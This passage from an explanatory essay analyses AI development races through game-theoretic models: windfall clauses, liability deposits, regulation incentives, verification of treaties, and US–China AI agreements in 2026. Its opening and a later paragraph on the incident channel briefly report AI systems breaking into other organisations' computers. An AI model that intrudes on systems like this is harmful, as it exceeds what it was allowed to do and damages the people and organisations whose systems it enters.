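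Both decisions came after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed, between July and September, that one of its AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so we can't assume these events caused it. Still, the timing of both decisions fits badly with Tan's prediction that limited disasters would not change how racing developers behave unless governments changed the payoffs.

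Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the delay. It had joined the stock market on 19 November, in the largest share offering on record, which raised $81 billion. A company with that much new money can wait six weeks, and it may benefit more from a reputation for caution than from an earlier start. Amodei also called for laws that would bind competitors as well as Anthropic. A year's delay while rivals caught up would be much stronger evidence that a company puts safety above winning. Still, the six-week delay shows that a developer can slow down without first being sure that everyone else will.

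### Profit, status, loyalty, fear and habit

Developers may race without considering humanity's future. Profit is the simplest explanation, and it is compatible with maximizing expected utility if the company counts only money. Because a company can lose no more than everything it has, human extinction would be no worse for it financially than bankruptcy. A company that reasoned this way would accept far more risk than its owners would personally, since extinction would kill them too.

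Status can have a similar effect, because only one developer can be first. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google declared a "code red". Three years later, the newsletter *AI Roundup 147* reports, OpenAI declared its own after Google's Gemini 3 overtook GPT-5 on important tests. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and the company reportedly shelved work on advertising and shopping agents. OpenAI reacted much like the players who answered a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, although a company can work faster without being less careful. In the same period, safety evaluations delayed the release of another version of Gemini.

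Loyalty to one's country or company can make a rival's victory seem worse than the evidence supports. It might explain why developers speak so often about China, but less about how American companies treat one another. Mathur reports that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China were the main concern, American companies could all slow down by several months and still be ahead. They mostly have not, which suggests that they are also racing each other, for money or prestige or because none trusts the rest to slow down too.

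Fear is the hardest motive to distinguish from calculation, because a frightened developer and a calculating one both speed up when a rival does. The calculating one, however, should take more care than the frightened one as its own system becomes riskier. The players in the paid race did not become noticeably more careful when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent, but they had little at stake, and a company with hundreds of safety researchers has more reason to notice the odds.

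Habit also affects behavior in races. In the paid race, people who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat that had prompted it was gone. A large AI company has already hired thousands of people, ordered chips and promised investors new models, so it can carry on without a new decision, but someone would have to take the blame for stopping.

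A few developers may race because they would welcome humanity's replacement, but even by Critch's highest estimates, the great majority would not. The majority have other plausible motives, and one person can have all of them at once. These motives would lead to different decisions if a company had good evidence that its rivals had stopped. A developer that raced out of fear of those rivals could then slow down, while one that wanted profits or glory would have strong reason to continue, because no one else would be competing for them.

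## Changing the payoffs: sharing, liability, rules and agreements

A developer racing for profit has little reason to slow down when its rivals do. It would have more reason if winning brought smaller gains or recklessness brought larger penalties. Governments and companies could arrange either in advance, and a developer that maximises expected utility would then act differently even if it remained just as selfish.

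### Sharing the prize

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away much of any extremely large profits. They wanted to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the promise to the 2013 race model and finds that it could also make the race safer.

In this version of the model, the winner gives a share τ (tau) of the prize to good causes. A firm may value those causes less than its own profits, so it also has a donation enmity, d. At d = 0 it is as happy to give the money away as to keep it, and at d = 1 it finds giving the money away as bad as a catastrophe. A safe win is then worth 1 − τd, and a rival's safe win is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), where e is enmity towards rivals. The donated money does the same good whoever wins, so the firms have less to fight over. They behave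 as if their enmity were

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2, both teams had an enmity of 0.5, and the leader's safety was only 0.4. The table shows what happens if both teams sign a windfall clause and their donation enmity is 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Value of the race to the leader | Value to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
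| **None** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **25%** | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| **50%** | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| **About 65%** | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| **100%** | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best with the smallest pledge that leads it to take full precautions. It loses 13 per cent of the value of a safe win, but it no longer runs a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe. It would gain from signing some clause if its donation enmity was below 0.71, so it should sign even if it liked the causes somewhat less than it liked its rival.

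Firms can also sign a clause before anyone knows who is ahead. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, the average risk of catastrophe is 23 per cent without a clause. Pledging the whole prize cuts that risk to zero, and both firms expect to gain if their donation enmity is below about 0.4. They gain more when the race is more dangerous. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the donation enmity below which both expect to gain rises to 0.83.

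A firm that refused to sign would still benefit from its rivals' caution, so the paper suggests a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. It finds that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, and concludes that the promise is credible.

That conclusion is too strong, because the temptation to break the promise is greatest after the race. In the example, a winner that keeps its promise gets 0.87, while one that breaks it gets 1. The paper acknowledges that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If the courts had only an even chance of enforcing the pledge, a pledge of 65 per cent would have the same effect as one of about 33 per cent, and the leader's safety would be 0.55 instead of 1.

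The model also treats the prize as divisible, like money. But if a government fears living under its rival's rule, the rival's giving to charity will do little to reduce that fear.

Tan considers a more direct kind of sharing, in which the loser gets a share S of the prize. Going first is then worth (1 − S)(1 − p)V − p|D| − I, and letting the rival go first is worth S(1 − p)V − p|D|. The harm from a catastrophe still cancels out, but the motive for going first shrinks as S grows. The suicide region disappears when S reaches

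S* = p|D|/(I + 2p|D|).

With p at 20 per cent, |D| at 9 and I at 0.1, the loser's share must be about 49 per cent. Smaller shares achieve little. If V is 1, a country that would get 40 per cent of the prize for coming second should still go first. Tan recommends setting the share above the threshold, because nobody knows the true risk and a delay does less harm than a catastrophe.

A country that expects to win is unlikely to promise its rival half the prize. If the prize is military dominance, the two cannot share it equally, because countries with equal power do not dominate each other.

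### Paying before the disaster

Liability works on the cost of launching. Tan's cancellation effect depends on a catastrophe harming both countries equally, whichever of them caused it. A penalty F that falls only on the country that launched does not cancel. Going first is then worth

(1 − p)V − p(|D| + F) − I,

and a country should go first only if V is above (I + pF)/(1 − p).

If F equals |D|, this threshold rises to 2.4 in the example, the upper edge of the original suicide region, but the country would still ignore the harm to its rival. To make it wait until the two countries together can expect to gain, F must equal 2|D|, or 18, which raises the threshold to 4.6. Tan calls this the double liability rule. By the same reasoning, the penalty in a race among ten countries would have to be ten times |D|.

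Tan accepts that nobody would be alive to collect damages if an AI killed everyone, and so proposes that developers put a large sum into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before launching. A developer would lose the money if it launched without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Tan adds that a developer cannot tell in advance whether an uncontrolled AI would cause a survivable disaster or kill everyone, so anything that discourages developers from risking a survivable disaster also discourages them from risking extinction.

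This answers the objection, and the deposit can be smaller than Tan's formula suggests. A developer multiplies a fine for causing a disaster by the chance of the disaster, but it is certain to lose the deposit if it launches without a certificate. At a risk of 20 per cent, a deposit of 3.6 therefore deters as much as a liability of 18. If V is 1, a deposit of 0.7 is enough to remove the advantage of going first.

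Even at 0.7, the deposit would be 70 per cent of the value of winning, and few companies could raise that much before they had won. Tan concedes that no company or state could afford the full amount, and that liability works best against disasters people would survive. A smaller deposit would still deter some launches, but a developer close to dominance might consider it worth paying.

Someone also has to hold the deposit and issue the certificate. A government can do this for companies under its own laws, but it has no such power over a foreign state and little reason to fine itself. Liability therefore suits a race between American companies better than one between the United States and China.

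### When regulation helps

Regulators can also slow unsafe developers directly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when this would help. Its race has much the same rules as the paid experiment described earlier, with unsafe developers moving s steps for every step that safe ones take.

The model has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Developers tend to copy whoever has earned more rather than calculate expected utility. In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than profits along the way, the two strategies that start safe do equally well, so the threat of retaliation brings no extra benefit.

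If all developers are unsafe, they share the same prize as they would if all were safe, but reach it s times faster. Being safe is therefore better for developers as a group only if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s.

A single developer faces a different choice. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer gets half a prize half of the time and otherwise nothing. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize half of the time and otherwise half a prize, which is three times as much on average. Safety is the better choice only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). A developer that maximised expected utility would use the same threshold if it had no idea what its rival would do.

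If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent:

| Risk of a setback | Best for developers as a group | What developers do | Effect of punishing unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful work |
| **33% to 78%** | Safe | Unsafe | Can make everyone better off |
| **Above 78%** | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

Caution spreads more easily in a long race, because profits along the way matter more than the final prize and customers may abandon a product if they learn that its maker ignored safety. Han and colleagues find that developers in such a race can even be too careful, in which case a regulator should encourage them to take risks.

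These figures do not apply to AI that could kill everyone, because in the model a developer that suffers a setback loses only what it has earned. An extended version shares the harm among the competitors but still excludes harm to people outside the race. If each developer also lost nine times the prize in a disaster, the limit of 33 per cent would fall below 2 per cent, and very little unsafe work would be useful.

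In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model careful developers who can punish careless ones themselves, for example by reporting them or refusing to share research. Punishing slows both sides. If it can stop an unsafe rival completely, caution prevails throughout the middle zone, even when the punisher is slowed just as much. But punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe work in the low-risk zone, where that work is beneficial in the model.

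Rewards avoid this problem. In one example, a developer can speed up a safe rival by three steps a round by giving up 1.5 steps itself. Safe developers that reward one another in this way can withstand competition from unsafe ones at any risk above 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for safe developers that don't give rewards. But a developer does even better by accepting rewards and giving none, so few keep giving them. In most of the middle zone, punishment works at least as well as rewards.

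Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are better while the risk is unknown, and that punishment is better once people know the risk is high. The case for rewards is weaker for an AI that might kill everyone, because wrongly punishing a harmless project would mostly cause delay, whereas rewarding careful developers with extra speed would leave less time for safety research.

Both models assume that every developer has equal influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers in networks, where each competes with its neighbours and may copy them. This changed little when all developers had about the same number of neighbours, but when a few had far more than the rest, unsafe work became less common at almost every level of risk, and regulation became less necessary. Regulators might therefore influence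 a whole industry by concentrating on a few central firms.

That advice suits the many companies that build products with AI better than it suits the leaders. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated populations of 100 to 1,024 developers, while only a handful of companies compete to build the most powerful systems. With so few companies, a regulator can supervise all of them, as long as they are under its jurisdiction.

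### Assurance and enforcement

No regulator has jurisdiction over both the United States and China, so the two states would have to agree to restrain themselves. If their race is a stag hunt, each side needs only assurance that the other is complying. The agreement also needs a penalty if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating even when the other complies.

Katzke and Futerman argue that assurance in a stag hunt can be far from perfect and still justify restraint. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

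The earlier model of building and pausing is more demanding. With W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should pause only if the chance that its rival is building is below 37 per cent. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a secret project at 50 per cent. If inspectors who would detect such a project 41 per cent of the time find nothing, the chance falls to 37 per cent, which is just low enough to justify pausing. If the risk of catastrophe were 11 per cent, the inspectors would need to detect 89 per cent of secret projects.

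At a risk of 5 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a state still has a reason to build even if inspections reassure it that its rival will pause. It gets 0.50 if it builds while its rival pauses, compared with 0 for keeping the agreement. But if the rival catches it early enough to start building too, it gets −0.45. Good inspections can therefore also deter cheating, which stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is above 53 per cent.

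To enforce an agreement, a rival has to discover cheating before the cheater wins. This is hardest near the end of a race, when a short burst of secret work might be enough to win. For that stage, Tan suggests combining inspections with a shared prize, so that a developer that is behind has less to fear from losing.

### What inspectors could check

States rarely agree to limit their weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and when it is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

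AI in general has both features, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty covering all AI to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence. When they wrote in late 2024, a project to build it would have needed enormous data centres that other countries could see from abroad. Nobody would yet depend on superintelligence. States could protect most of their secrets by keeping military computers out of the data centres where companies train the largest models.

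Data centres are the easiest part of an agreement to check. Satellites can find a large building, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the site, monitoring devices on the chips, independent auditors or whistleblowers to find that out. Katzke and Futerman favour combining several of these, so that a cheat would have to evade them all. They warn that checking would be harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or do it with much less computing power.

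Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks that many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day on the problem. He gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which each wanted proof during the Cold War that the other was giving up bombers. They eventually settled on sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from above. The two sides in an AI race could similarly destroy equal numbers of chips, or use chips that stop working when they cannot report their location.

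The bombers are an encouraging precedent, but each side knew roughly how many the other had. Ord acknowledges that nobody knows how many chips people have smuggled into China. Destroying a thousand chips in public proves little if a hundred thousand more may be hidden.

Ord also expects leaders to take the danger more seriously as AI improves, because they will see what it can do instead of having to imagine it. In the earlier models, this would raise their estimates of p and |D| and turn the game into a stag hunt. This assumes that progress is gradual enough for frightening systems to appear before uncontrollable ones. Katzke and Futerman likewise consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

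Ord prefers a moratorium, which would last until society decided to lift it, to a pause that would end automatically. A moratorium could go wrong if developers kept buying chips and all waited just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. Restricting the few companies that make chip-making equipment could reduce this danger. A long moratorium might also discourage investors from betting on its end.

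A change in moral attitudes would alter the utilities themselves. Ord points out that most scientists refrain from cloning people because they do not want to do it, not because inspectors watch every laboratory. If AI researchers came to see building superintelligence as shameful, many would refuse to do it, whatever the pay. But nearly everyone able to build such a system would have to accept the norm, since one well-funded group of dissenters could break it.

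### What the United States and China have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments had begun talks on AI by late 2026, but the talks were not about slowing its development. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

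The dialogue's American name is misleading, because Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". The two governments have therefore not opened talks on banning superintelligence in the sense Katzke and Futerman mean.

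The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. One likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country.

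In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to settle which operations count as major.

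These agreements could reduce the danger without changing the race much. A warning channel makes one country less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. Better testing could lower the risk from both countries' systems. Neither measure makes winning less valuable or lets one country see whether the other is holding back. Bessent said that the military agreement would not affect the competition (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

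The United States is meanwhile trying to widen its lead. On 16 November it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In the 2013 race model, a bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful, but being careful uses up some of the lead. Bessent said that American companies must keep the lead. He also said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was developing its own. If that continues, location trackers in American chips will reveal less about what China is building.

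The ideas that would slow development, such as Bostrom's joint suspension of large training runs and the binding laws that Amodei wants, remain proposals. American laws could slow the race between American companies without China's consent, but only by as much as Congress was willing to let the national lead shrink. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. According to VOA, he said this was because China is behind but still close enough to believe that it can catch up.
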